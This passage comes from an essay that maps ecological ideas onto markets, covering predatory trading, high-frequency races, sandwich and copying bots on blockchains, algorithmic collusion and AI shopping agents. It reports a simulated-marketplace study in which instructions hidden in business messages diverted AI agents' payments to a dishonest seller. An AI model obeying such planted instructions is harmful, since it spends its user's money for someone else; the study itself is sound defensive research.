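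A specialisation index measures how unevenly a learner's affinity is spread across the regimes. It is 0 if the spread is even and 1 if all the affinity is in one regime. The right-hand column gives the share of affinity in a learner's main regime that each score implies, assuming there are four regimes and the remaining affinity is spread evenly across the other three.

| Learning rule | Index | Share in main regime |
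|---|---|---|
| Methods chosen at random | 0.13 | about 53% |
| Only the winner learns | 0.33 | about 70% |
| Only the winner learns, plus a bonus in its main regime | 0.75 | about 92% |

More than half of the headline score of 0.75 depends on the bonus, which rewards a learner for already being a specialist. Without the bonus, affinity doesn't affect what a learner does. It is only a running record of where the learner has won, which is why even random choices score above zero.

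The remaining difference, between 0.13 and 0.33, comes from a rule that prevents losers from learning. A learner that wins a few early rounds in rising markets gets better in those markets and wins more, while the others can't copy its method or find out that their own is worse. Li says that softer competition, with several winners per round, would weaken the effect, but didn't test this. Three standard learning methods averaged about 0.17, barely above random choice, though Li didn't tune them for this task.

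Li's formal argument doesn't quite fit the program either. It assumes that a learner can move to a less crowded regime, but in the program the data determine the regime and every learner competes in every round. Li also found that the specialised groups forecast 26.5% better than groups that used the single best method throughout. A single learner that changed method with the regime might do as well, and Li acknowledges that the paper lacks this comparison.

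Li showed that identical learners can separate if early luck turns into lasting skill and nobody can copy the winner. Agents running on the same language model don't usually meet those conditions. They start with the same skills, and an operator can paste whatever one agent discovers into the instructions of all the others.

Agents running on the same model also don't always separate when it would help them. In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, identical agents given the same warning about crowding mostly ended up on the same road, although an even split would have made the average trip much shorter.

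## Predation on other agents' predictable behaviour

Copies of the same AI model could become prey because they are easy to predict: a rival can rent the model, put it in the same situation many times and see what it does. In Farmer's equations, a predator gains by already holding what its prey is about to buy, and the prey loses. This works only if the predator can predict the prey's next move and trade before the prey has finished, and if the prey keeps behaving the same way after losing money.

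### Selling alongside a forced seller

*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models prey that is forced to trade. A large trader is in financial trouble, perhaps because a lender wants its money back, and has to sell everything it holds. The other large traders know this. The rest of the market consists of long-term investors, who buy more as the price falls and don't try to predict where it will go next.

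In their numerical example, two large traders hold eight shares each and the price is 116. The price falls by 1 for each share they sell and rises by 1 for each share they buy. The shares will eventually pay 140 on average, so a healthy trader wants to hold the maximum of ten. When one trader has to sell, the other does better by selling its own eight shares at the same time and then buying ten than by waiting and then buying two.

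| | Healthy trader waits | Sells at the same time | Sells first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | 108 | 100 | 100 |
| Final price | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Forced seller receives | 896 | 864 | 832 |
| Healthy trader's net cost of reaching ten shares | 218 | 186 | 154 |

The healthy trader saves 32 by selling at the same time as the forced seller, who receives 32 less. The long-term investors break even because they sell the extra shares back at the prices they paid. So a predator doesn't have to be faster than its prey, although being faster doubles its gain here. The predator keeps selling below 110 even though it knows the price will end up at 110. It sells its last share for about 101 and buys it back for about 100.50.

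Competition between predators protects the prey to some extent, because each predator wants to buy back before the others do. Suppose a third of the large traders have to sell, and the large traders hold the same total number of shares however many there are. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's equations, the price then falls below its final level by 3.3 with two predators, 0.8 with six and 0.3 with eighteen. Even with very many predators, the forced sellers receive less than they would in a quiet sale, because the price drops sooner.

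If the healthy traders have enough unused capacity, there is no predation. They compete for the shares, start buying at once, and the price rises. A seller in such a market gains by announcing its sale in advance. Being predictable is therefore dangerous only when few others can take the opposite side.

If a trader must sell once its wealth falls below some threshold, predators can also force it to sell by pushing the price down. Its sales may then lower the price enough to force the next trader to sell. For this reason Brunnermeier and Pedersen advise funds to keep their risk rules flexible and confidential. They point to the crash of 1987, when many institutions followed rules that required them to sell after prices fell, and more aggressive traders apparently sold ahead of them. The automatic risk rules in Kohli's simulation of AI portfolio managers would be an obvious target, especially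 if many agents shared the same settings.

Most of the real cases cited are anecdotes. The best known is the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose trading partners allegedly sold the same assets while it was collapsing in 1998.

### What fast traders do around large orders

There is better evidence on ordinary large orders, which institutions split into small pieces and trade over hours or days. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) compares four institutional investors' trades in 30 Swedish shares from 2011 to early 2013 with those of ten large high-frequency firms, which the exchange identified by name. On average, the institutions' 5,136 orders were worth $2.2 million, were split into 156 pieces and took a little over four hours.

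When an institution was buying, the fast firms at first helped by selling, building up a short position of about $20,000. If the order was still running after about seven hours, they switched to buying and eventually accumulated about $300,000 of shares. Only about a sixth of the buy orders lasted that long. The early selling looks like normal market making, since the firms behaved similarly in comparable periods when none of the four institutions was trading. The later switch seems to be a response to the order itself.

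The fast firms needed hours to notice the order, and much of the price change was permanent. In the forced-sale model, by contrast, predators trade alongside their prey from the start and the price later recovers. The institutions usually seem to have known something about the company, and the fast firms captured part of the value of that knowledge by joining in late. An average order had a lasting price effect of 0.06%, compared with 0.15% for orders that attracted one standard deviation more of this trading.

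The same increase was associated with $4,480 of extra cost to the institution, about the total cost of an average order, but only $850 of extra profit for the fast firms. Timing may explain some of the difference. An institution with good information buys when the price is going to rise anyway, which would raise its measured cost even if no fast firm took part. Van Kervel and Menkveld make no claim about causation.

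They also point out that institutions as a group may not lose. Fast firms might accept small losses early on to find large orders, in which case large orders subsidise small ones. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2018) is consistent with this, and suggests that the same firm can help some orders while preying on others. After a change in regulation reduced fast traders' activity, the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which hurts small traders. But institutions' trades moved prices less, particularly when the institutions were well informed.

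The prey also reacted. Once the fast firms had changed sides, the institutions' share of trading volume fell by about half.

### When learning algorithms stop competing

Predators would do better if they didn't race one another to buy back the asset they sold. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model they can't see each other's trades, so they can't punish a predator that buys back early. Learning algorithms may find a way to avoid the race anyway.

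Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market where several learning programs have information about an asset and trade it without communicating with each other. If each program trades aggressively on its information, they compete their profits away, much like the traders who shared a price pattern in Farmer's calculation. Instead, the programs often learned to trade less aggressively, and earned more than they would have under competition.

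As Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains, the programs use Q-learning, which keeps a table of scores for each action in each situation. After every trade, the program updates one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × latest result

The learning rate α sets how much the latest result counts. The program usually picks the action with the highest score, but it sometimes tries another at random, and does so less and less often.

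When there is little random trading in the market, the programs can tell from the price whether somebody has traded too aggressively. Each program learns that if it pushes the price past a certain point, the others will trade aggressively for a while, and it will lose more than it gained. Goldstein calls this "artificial intelligence". When there is a medium amount of random trading, the programs compete more or less normally.

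When there is a lot of random trading, the programs collude again, this time by accident. Suppose aggressive trading has a score of 10, cautious trading has a score of 5, and α is 0.1. One unlucky aggressive trade that loses 50 reduces the first score to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, which is 4. The program then switches to cautious trading, and because it experiments less over time, it may never correct the low score. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". In both cases, trading becomes more expensive for everyone else and prices contain less information.

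In ecological terms, the speculators become mutualists, at the expense of the traders on the other side. Agents built on language models may not behave the same way. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had Q-learning programs and language models decide when to withdraw money from a mutual fund. The Q-learning investors coordinated well, though they withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. The language-model investors disagreed about what would happen, which made them worse at coordinating and harder to predict.

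### Speculators who create the trend they exploit

A forced seller's trades move the price on their own, and predators take advantage. A speculator can also create a price rise to exploit investors who chase rising prices.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied this with programs that plan ahead instead of only reacting to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes how these speculators start a bubble by trading heavily in the same direction. Trend-chasing investors make the bubble bigger, and the speculators then sell to them. The same scheme works in reverse with falling prices.

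Jointly inflating a bubble is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the bubble is large, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the group has little means of punishing whoever prevented it. The planning programs overcame both problems without communicating, by using rules that tied their trades to the price. They converged on this behaviour when trend chasing was strong.

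Farmer's price rule suggests why it has to be strong. With liquidity of $100 million, speculators who buy $1 million of a $100 share raise its price to about $101, and pay $101. If trend followers then buy $0.5 million, the price reaches $101.50. The speculators' own sale lowers it to $100.50, so they lose 50 cents a share. If the trend followers buy $1.5 million, the price reaches $102.50, and the speculators sell at $101.50 and gain 50 cents. Under this rule, the scheme pays only when each dollar of buying brings in more than a dollar from the followers. (This leaves out any later trades by the followers, who might well sell once the price turns.)

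Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms are more credible than experiments on people, since an algorithm doesn't react to being in a laboratory. That is a fair argument for trusting the scores algorithms earn in an experiment, but it doesn't show that the simulated market resembles a real one. The trend followers, which are the prey, are the least realistic part of the simulation, because the experiments train only the speculators and real trend followers might learn too. Nobody has the data to check whether they do, because researchers can't tell which traders use which algorithms.

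Some related work suggests that such programs could at least find their prey. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) tested whether learning traders could exploit predictable returns and infer hidden demand from prices. The traders' responses were broadly like those of the rational ideal, but smaller in magnitude.

### Why traders join a herd instead of opposing it

Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, finds that in one kind of market, other traders never bet against trend followers who push a price too far, even though they might be expected to do so and steady the market.

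The market is an automated market maker, a pool of two assets whose price follows a formula, common in cryptocurrency trading. A herd buys after every rise and sells after every fall. Profit-seeking agents can join the herd for one period, bet against it or stay out. On average, joining earns

λ × h × q − κ

where λ is the price impact of a trade, h is the size of the herd, q is the probability that the price keeps moving in the same direction, and κ is the fee. Betting against the herd earns −λ × h × q − κ, which is always a loss.

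The joiners also make the trend last longer, so they raise q for one another. In Aldridge's example, λ is 1, h is 0.3 and the fee is 0.2. With no joiners, q is 0.62 and joining earns 0.185 before the fee, which is less than the fee. If everyone joins, q rises to 0.72 and joining earns 0.216, enough to cover it. When 15% of the learning agents started as joiners, under 1% were joiners at the end. When 40% started as joiners, 98% were joiners at the end. A typical run of falling prices lasted 2.6 periods with the herd alone and 3.6 with everyone joining.

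This is the opposite of crowding, and it conflicts with Farmer's view that trend followers hurt each other. The results differ because the two models assume traders pay different prices. In Farmer's model, everyone trades at the new price, so buyers pay the full price increase they cause. Aldridge's traders pay, on average, a price halfway between old and new, and their own effect on the price cancels out between buying and selling. Without that cost, nothing limits the number of predators, so the result may not hold in a market where large trades are expensive. Aldridge also doesn't calculate how much the herd loses to the joiners.

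Dedicated market makers can steady the price, because they earn a fee for taking the other side of trades. On their own, they shorten the runs of falling prices to 2.0 periods. But in a second example, they all leave when the joiners' capital reaches 0.51 and don't return until it falls below 0.21.

A regulator who watches volatility would miss most of this behaviour. A market full of trend followers can have the same volatility as one full of traders who oppose trends, even though price falls last 6.3 periods on average in the first and 1.2 in the second. The two markets differ in how often one price move follows another in the same direction. In hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies from 2024 to 2026, that measure showed no net herding, so the evidence so far is only theoretical.

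### AI agents that shop and negotiate

Outside financial markets, a predator needs another way to profit from its predictions, such as bargaining. Suppose a shopping agent may spend up to $100 and always raises its offer by $5 when a seller refuses. A seller who predicts this and would accept $60 can keep refusing until the offer reaches $100. The agent then pays $20 more than it would under an even split, and it will overpay again in similar negotiations if it keeps following the same rule.

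AI agents also read what other agents write, so they can be persuaded and deceived as well as predicted. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) warns that agents could exploit gaps in each other's information, manipulate a shared market or deceive one another. It describes many of these threats as possible but not yet widely seen.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested ways to manipulate AI agents in a simulated market, where customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents to order meals or hire contractors. Some businesses made false claims about their reputation or hid instructions to the customer's agent in their messages. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions diverted all the payments to the dishonest business. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic.

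The customers' agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, so a fast reply gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a better offer. This meets the conditions for predation in a market, since the habit is predictable, moving first is rewarded, and customers keep coming. Unlike the weakness to hidden instructions, the habit appeared in every model tested. Developers have since replaced those models, so the numbers describe agents from 2025. Still, the differences between the models suggest that better training can remove a vulnerability to crude manipulation without removing a more ordinary habit.

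Agents can also lose by being worse at bargaining. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that different models got significantly different deals for their users, and that some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded employees' real belongings. Items sold for about $20 on average, and agents running on the larger Opus model got prices a few dollars better than those running on the smaller Haiku model. The people with the weaker agents didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse deals.

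Whether a stronger agent preys on a weaker one by negotiating a better price depends on what the deal is compared with. Someone who sells an old bicycle for $35 instead of $40 is still better off than if nobody had bought it, so the two agents are mutualists compared with no deal. But compared with a deal between equally skilled agents, the stronger agent has taken $5 from the weaker one.

### Whether prey that can be retrained stays prey

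Trend followers who keep losing money eventually run out of it, which also limits the traders who prey on them and can produce the cycles that ecologists study. An AI agent's behaviour can change much faster. The language-model traders that Ouyang and Sui tested expected recent price movements to continue, which would make them easy to exploit with an engineered trend, but new instructions could weaken the habit.

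Only some of the prey may need to change. In Aldridge's example where everyone joins the herd, the formula puts the profit before the fee at just under 0.2 once the herd shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.279. Retraining 7% of the herd would therefore make joining unprofitable, and the joiners would leave. They wouldn't come back even if the herd returned to its old size, because without joiners the trend is too short for joining to cover the fee. The 7% depends on the fee Aldridge chose, but the general point seems sound wherever predators need each other's help.

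Noticing the loss is harder. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example, the forced seller's shares are worth 928 at the starting price. The seller loses 32 through its own selling and another 32 to the predator, but from its records it would see only that the sale went badly. Professional investors measure such costs closely, and the institutions that van Kervel and Menkveld studied slowed their trading partway through an order. Someone whose shopping agent overpays by a few dollars has little reason to check.

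Retraining an agent replaces one predictable habit with another. If a developer updates every copy at once, rivals can start testing the new version on the day it comes out. Random behaviour would be harder to exploit, but a randomising agent would sometimes walk away from a good deal. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, similarly argues that only genuine randomness by central banks will stay effective against AI traders that learn how officials respond.

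Brunnermeier's larger worry is that AI agents can learn how people think while people can't anticipate the agents, which would make humans the prey, with no way to retrain them. The paper presents this as a speculative scenario to prepare for. Goldstein reports early theoretical work in which human traders often keep an advantage over AI, perhaps partly because they have sources of information that the algorithms lack.

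Retraining doesn't help an agent whose situation makes its behaviour predictable. An agent that must buy computing time before a deadline, or sell what it has because its budget is gone, is as predictable as a fund whose lender is demanding repayment. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, other traders with spare capital protect such a seller because they would rather buy from it than sell ahead of it.

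## Parasitism by front-running and copying

A trading strategy is parasitic if it depends on other people continuing to trade, takes a small part of each transaction, and adds little in return. Parasitism has the same signs in the interaction matrix as predation. The difference is that a parasite takes only a little from its host each time and the host survives, whereas a forced seller can lose a large sum to predators in one sale.

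Most of the argument over parasitism is about whether a strategy contributes anything to the market. High-frequency traders use their speed to trade ahead of slower investors, and critics say this unfairly disadvantages anyone without expensive equipment. Defenders reply that fast traders make markets more efficient and liquid (Romero 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*).

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2020) describes a model in which the fastest traders post offers that anyone can accept, which is useful, but also pick off other traders' out-of-date offers, which is harmful. Van Kervel and Menkveld found fast firms that helped large orders at first and traded against them later. It therefore makes more sense to call some trades parasitic than whole firms.

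Parasitism is also a poor description of arbitrage. Arbitrageurs profit from other people's trading, but they keep prices in different markets from drifting apart by buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* estimates that 19 of them made $233.8 million, or about $32 per trade, between August 2023 and March 2025 from price gaps between ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges and exchanges on the Ethereum blockchain.

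### A sandwich attack with numbers

Sandwich bots, which trade on blockchain exchanges, fit the description much better. A blockchain is a public record that many computers keep jointly and extend one block of transactions at a time. A new trade waits, often in public view, until someone assembles the next block and decides the order of its trades. A bot that detects a large pending purchase can buy just before it and sell just after.

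Many of these exchanges use automated market makers, which are the pools of two assets in Aldridge's model of herding. A common pricing rule keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds $1 million and 1 million tokens, so a token costs about $1, and a user is about to spend $10,000 on tokens.

| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot spends $10,000 | 1,010,000 | 990,099 | Bot gets 9,901 tokens |
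| User spends $10,000 | 1,020,000 | 980,392 | User gets 9,707 tokens |
| Bot sells its tokens | 1,009,802 | 990,293 | Bot gets $10,198 |

Without the bot, the user would have received 9,901 tokens. The user loses 194 tokens, about 2% of the purchase, and the bot makes $198. The trader who bought ahead of the pension fund in the earlier example did the same thing, but had to know the fund's plans, while the bot only has to read the queue.

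Users can limit the damage by setting the smallest number of tokens they will accept. If this user had refused to accept less than 99% of the quoted amount, the bot could have spent only about $5,000 before the user's trade, and its profit would have been about $100. Pools also charge fees. A fee of 0.3% per trade would reduce the bot's $198 profit to $137. It would also make attacking any single purchase of less than about $3,000 unprofitable, because the purchase would move the price by less than the bot pays in fees.

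### Bidding wars between bots

When several bots spot the same opportunity on Ethereum, the one that offers the highest fee usually goes first. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues recorded the resulting auctions in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019). A bot raises its bid by resending the same trade with a higher fee.

One auction began in November 2018 when someone offered ten times the market price for an obscure token, probably by mistake. Whoever bought the token elsewhere and sold it to this person would make about $267. Two bots sent 85 bids between them in under 14 seconds. The fee rate started at 25 units and reached 134 after five seconds, when one bot won. Bids kept rising to nearly 8,900, apparently because the bots had not yet detected that the auction was over. The winner paid about $5 in fees, and the loser paid about $1.50 for a trade that failed.

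Since losers pay too, bidding could use up the whole prize, but at the time it rarely did. Winners kept a median of 65% of the revenue in 138,948 trades, and most opportunities attracted only one bot. Daian and colleagues suspected that even rival bots kept their bids low without any agreement, much as Dou and colleagues' learning programs later did in simulation.

Competition on Ethereum now seems far stronger. In March 2026 a public dashboard showed that sandwich bots had made $4.7 million in profit over 30 days, after $1.4 million in fees. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on a forum run by the blockchain research group Flashbots, traces 99% of that profit to three trades that the dashboard had miscalculated. In one, a user spent $1.44 and the bot made nothing, but the dashboard showed a profit of $1.79 million. Without the three trades, the bots made roughly $50,000, or less than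 $1 per attack. Nearly all the proceeds went on fees, which the network partly destroys and partly pays to block producers.

Bots can still make a lot of money where fewer rivals see the same trade. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) counted attacks made between July 2023 and June 2026 on trades that were supposed to be protected from front-running, including only bots with at least 100 attacks.

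| Blockchain | Attacks | Bots | Profit after fees | Share of takings spent on fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million | 10% |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $643,000 | 29% |
| Ethereum, private trades only | 30,607 | 7 | $255,000 | 59% |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $2,400 | 20% |

The average attack on Solana made about $12. Nearly 12 million of these attacks happened after January 2025, and there were still about 20,000 a day in the first half of 2026.

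Competition between bots can greatly reduce the profit from an attack. Ethereum sometimes discards a block that other computers have already seen, which unintentionally reveals the private trades inside it. Some of these trades then appear in the public queue, where any bot can find them. Others are visible only to bots that inspect discarded blocks. The median attack made one cent after fees on trades that had appeared in the queue, and $37 on the others. Fees took 76% of the proceeds in the first group and 11% in the second. This comparison covers only 1,178 attacks, but the difference is large.

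### Copying bots and the traders who bait them

A sandwich bot has to predict how its victim's trade will move the price, but a copying bot doesn't need to work out how a trade makes money. It takes a pending trade, replaces the sender's address with its own, simulates the result, and pays to go first if the copy would be profitable. According to one simulation, this method could have made $35.4 million on Ethereum over 32 months.

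Traders responded by sending their trades through programs that accept calls only from the owner's address. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool, APE, that gets around this defence. APE simulates the pending trade and finds the check that blocks the copy. It then makes its own version of the victim's program without the check and directs the proceeds to itself. This takes 0.07 seconds on average, well within the roughly 13 seconds between Ethereum blocks at the time.

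In the year to July 2022, APE could have made $149.0 million on Ethereum and $42.7 million on another blockchain, BNB Smart Chain. The simulation assumes that APE always gets ahead of its rivals, so a real bot would have made less. More than a third of the money would have come from copying 35 known thefts. Qin and colleagues therefore suggest a benevolent use, in which a block producer copies a theft before it goes through and returns the money to its owner.

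Competition would probably take much of the gain. In November 2026 an attacker found a way to drain an investment vault on Ethereum, and a bot copied the method and withdrew $1.91 million of the $3.42 million taken. The bot spent much of this bidding for priority. The builders who assemble blocks ended up with $1.78 million, more than the original attacker, according to Radar Digital's *Ethereum*.

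A bot that acts on anything that looks profitable is also easy to bait. Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* describes how JaredFromSubway, one of the most active bots on Ethereum, lost about $7.5 million in June 2026. An attacker created imitation tokens and rigged pools that seemed to offer good trades. To make the trades, the bot gave the attacker's programs permission to move its funds, and the attacker later used that permission to take the funds.

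Sandwich bots must buy before they can sell, so anyone who can separate the two trades may leave them holding tokens that nobody wants. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made $25 million in about 12 seconds at the expense of traders using bots on Ethereum. Prosecutors said they lured the bots with a bait-and-switch. The brothers exploited a flaw in MEV-Boost, software used by most of the computers that check Ethereum's blocks.

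Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and other crimes in 2024, and a jury failed to reach a verdict in 2025. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). She ruled that the prosecutors had not shown any material misrepresentation, and noted that the market had no rules against such conduct. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the false entries the brothers put in a block had no effect on the software that released the other traders' transactions. The ruling doesn't make baiting bots legal in general, and the result might be different on a regulated exchange or with a material false statement.

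### Races between fast traders

On a stock exchange, orders don't wait in public view, but speed can still be worth money. Suppose a market maker is offering a share at £10.00 when an index jumps and the share becomes worth £10.01. The market maker rushes to cancel the offer while other firms rush to accept it. All of them see the news at the same time, but the exchange handles messages one by one, so the first message to arrive succeeds.

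These races can't be seen in ordinary market data, which leaves out failed orders. Aquilina and colleagues (*The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2022) obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records for nine weeks in 2015 and used the failed attempts to trade or cancel to identify who had lost.

A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The margins were so small that about 4% of the time, the exchange's computers processed the winner first even though the loser's message had arrived earlier. Races made up about 22% of the trading volume in these shares, and three firms won 55% of them.

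The average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all trading, the cost was about half a basis point (0.005%), or 50p on a £10,000 trade. The user in the sandwich example lost about 2%, 400 times as much. Even so, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that without the races, investors would pay 17% less for the ability to trade immediately, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide. The worldwide figure is rough because it extrapolates from nine weeks of trading in one country, more than a decade ago.

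### Hiding, batching and delaying orders

Traders can defend against a bot that reads the queue by staying out of it. According to *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, 85% of trades on Ethereum's blockchain exchanges, and 95% of the trading volume, now go through private channels. Victims seem to learn quickly, as Mancino and Rezzoli (2025) found in *Sandwiched and Silent* that about 40% moved to private channels within 60 days of an attack.

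Private channels leak, however. Some of them show pending trades to selected bots, which bid for the right to trade just afterwards and share the profit with the user. Heimbach and colleagues matched 63% of the private trades attacked on Ethereum to at least one such auction. One auction reveals only part of each trade and another mixes real trades with decoys, but a bot that watches both can identify the real trades by matching the entries. The evidence that the auctions leaked the attacked trades is circumstantial, since the trades may have leaked somewhere else.

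Privacy also gives little protection to a trader with regular habits. On the Base blockchain, three accounts made purchases of a similar size roughly every two minutes, over 230 times. A bot appears to have sandwiched them by predicting the next purchase, without seeing any pending orders. It made a profit on only 51% of its attempts and took in $206, so guessing works much less well than seeing the order. But an AI agent that buys on a timer would have the same weakness.

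The Tron blockchain handles trades in order of arrival to prevent front-running, and the Tron project says this blocks about 98% of it. The twelve Tron bots still succeeded in 74–96% of their attacks, probably by spotting a trade early and getting their own order to the block producer faster. The rule stops bots from buying a place at the front, but it gives them a reason to compete on speed, as traders do on a stock exchange.

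Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed to end the races with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, then fills them at a single price. If the interval is a tenth of a second, a lead of 10 millionths of a second matters only when the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of the interval. Otherwise, everyone's orders reach the same auction, and the traders have to compete on price.

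A single price would also prevent a sandwich attack within one batch, since the bot would buy and sell at the same price. The bot could still buy in one batch and sell in the next if it knew a large order was coming. Batching therefore works best when orders stay secret until the auction.

Several exchanges have proposed delays, or "speed bumps", instead. Delaying every message equally changes nothing, because the fastest message still arrives first. Delaying only orders that accept an existing offer gives market makers time to cancel their offers, which protects them from sniping. It also lets them back out when an ordinary investor tries to trade, so displayed prices are less dependable.

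### Free-riding and copying among AI systems

An AI agent that searches for bargains, suppliers or software bugs can attract copiers if others see what it chooses. Suppose a search costs $10 in computing time and finds a bargain worth $100, and a copier gets there first with probability p. The searcher's average profit is

100 × (1 − p) − 10

which is negative once p is above 0.9. Beyond that point searching doesn't pay, and the copiers have nothing left to copy. Grossman and Stiglitz found the same problem in markets where prices reveal everything that informed traders know. The clearest documented free-riders of this kind are still the copying bots on blockchains, which are simple programs and not language-model agents.

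AI developers can also copy a rival's model by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to train a small model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. In later tests, such imitations reproduced the original's style much better than its knowledge.

The practice has since grown. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, but one would expect a copier that depends on its host's latest work to switch this quickly.

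Distillation only partly fits the definition of parasitism. The copier needs the host while it collects answers, and again when it updates its copy to match a newer version. In between, the copier's model works without the host and can take the host's customers, which makes the two competitors. The host may not notice any loss at first, because the copier pays for the answers like any other customer.

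Hidden instructions that divert an agent's payments, as in Microsoft's simulated marketplace, are closer to parasites that change their host's behaviour, because the agent keeps working but partly for someone else's benefit.

### When the host's owner can change the rules

A biological host can only evolve defences slowly, but the people who run a market can change its rules overnight. On Solana, for example, Jito, a company whose software many block producers (validators) use, ran a queue where bots could see pending trades. Jito closed the queue in March 2024 because it harmed users. The organisations that direct users' deposits to validators then withdrew support, in three rounds, from validators they believed were helping sandwich bots.

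| Period | Attacks per day | Trades directly before and after the victim's | Attacks in blocks of suspect validators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue open, from July 2023 | 9,000 | 54% | 50% |
| Queue closed, from March 2024 | 28,000 | 87% | 7% |
| First removal, from June 2024 | 46,000 | 84% | 16% |
| Second removal, from February 2025 | 26,000 | 18% | 9% |
| Third removal, from October 2025 | 20,000 | 1% | 2% |

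("Suspect" here means that the validator's blocks contained over 1.5 times their share of attacks.)

The first row does not show that attacks rose steeply, passing 100,000 a day shortly before the queue closed. Closing it caused an immediate drop, but the bots recovered within months. After the second removal they changed their method, and by the end 96% of attacks placed the bot's purchase and sale in different blocks. Attacks fell by more than half from mid-2024, though changes in trading volume may explain some of the decline.

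The attacks then became concentrated among users of a few trading apps. Axiom, the app with the most victims, had marked 98.5% of its attacked trades with a flag that forbids front-running. The flag works only for trades sent by one route, and most of the attacks seem to have come by another.

Removing the parasites depends as much on the willingness of the people in charge as on their ability. Block producers are in the best position to stop sandwich attacks, but they also collect much of what the bots pay in fees. *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades* (Wise, 2026) reports an investigator's allegation that some Solana validators sell an early view of the trades they receive, starting at about $1,000 a month. Stock exchanges similarly sell the fast connections and data that firms use to race each other.

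Owners have a stronger reason to act when the parasites endanger the whole system. Daian and colleagues warned that if trades in past blocks were valuable enough, block producers might rewrite those blocks to take the profit. Users could then no longer rely on completed transactions being final.

An AI developer has an interest in stopping rivals from copying its model, and it can close accounts, limit how many questions a customer asks, or withhold some of the model's reasoning. But copiers want the same answers that paying customers want, so a developer could not make its model impossible to copy without withholding most of what it sells.

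## How trading strategies replace one another, and how fast

Succession, the replacement of dominant strategies by others, took only months among the sandwich bots on Solana, because each attack's profit or loss is known within seconds. Succession is far slower in most of finance, largely because it takes years to tell a good strategy from a lucky one.

### When a new strategy can invade

A new strategy usually starts small. Farmer borrows a test from population genetics, in which the new strategy has too little capital to affect prices. If it makes a profit, its capital grows and it invades the market.

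Take a trend follower that compares the latest price with the price θ periods earlier and buys in proportion to the rise. It needs one period to place its order, so it can first profit from a price change two periods after the one it saw. Its average return is proportional to

σ² × [ρ(2) + ρ(3) + … + ρ(θ+1)]

where σ² is the variance of the price changes and ρ(k) is the correlation between price changes k periods apart, before the newcomer arrives.

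Value investors create a suitable pattern by accident. Suppose their capital is a tenth of the market's liquidity, and the price rises by 1% although their estimate of the share's value hasn't changed. In the next period they sell, which lowers the price by 0.1%. The share is now slightly cheaper, so they buy a little back, which raises the price by 0.01%. A trend follower with θ = 1 sees the 1% rise, buys during the 0.1% fall, and owns the share when the price rises again.

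The same trend follower can't invade a market full of other trend followers. If they have the capital that the value investors had, they respond to a 1% price rise by buying, which raises the price another 0.1% in the next period. They then cut their holdings because the price is rising more slowly, and the price falls by 0.09%. The newcomer buys when the others do and still holds the share when the price falls.

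However, a trend follower with a shorter horizon can invade a market of trend followers with longer ones. If the incumbents look back 40 days, Farmer's approximation for long horizons implies that newcomers profit when they look back fewer than 39 days and do best at 20, half the incumbents' horizon. Newcomers that look back more than 40 days lose money.

A new strategy can invade a market without replacing the strategies already there. The trend follower in the first example profits from a pattern that value investors create, so it would lose those profits if it drove them out. The test also can't show what happens once the newcomer is large enough to move prices. Farmer expects new strategies to weaken old patterns and create new ones as a side effect, so a market may accumulate strategies as well as replace them.

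### Learning speed in an artificial stock market

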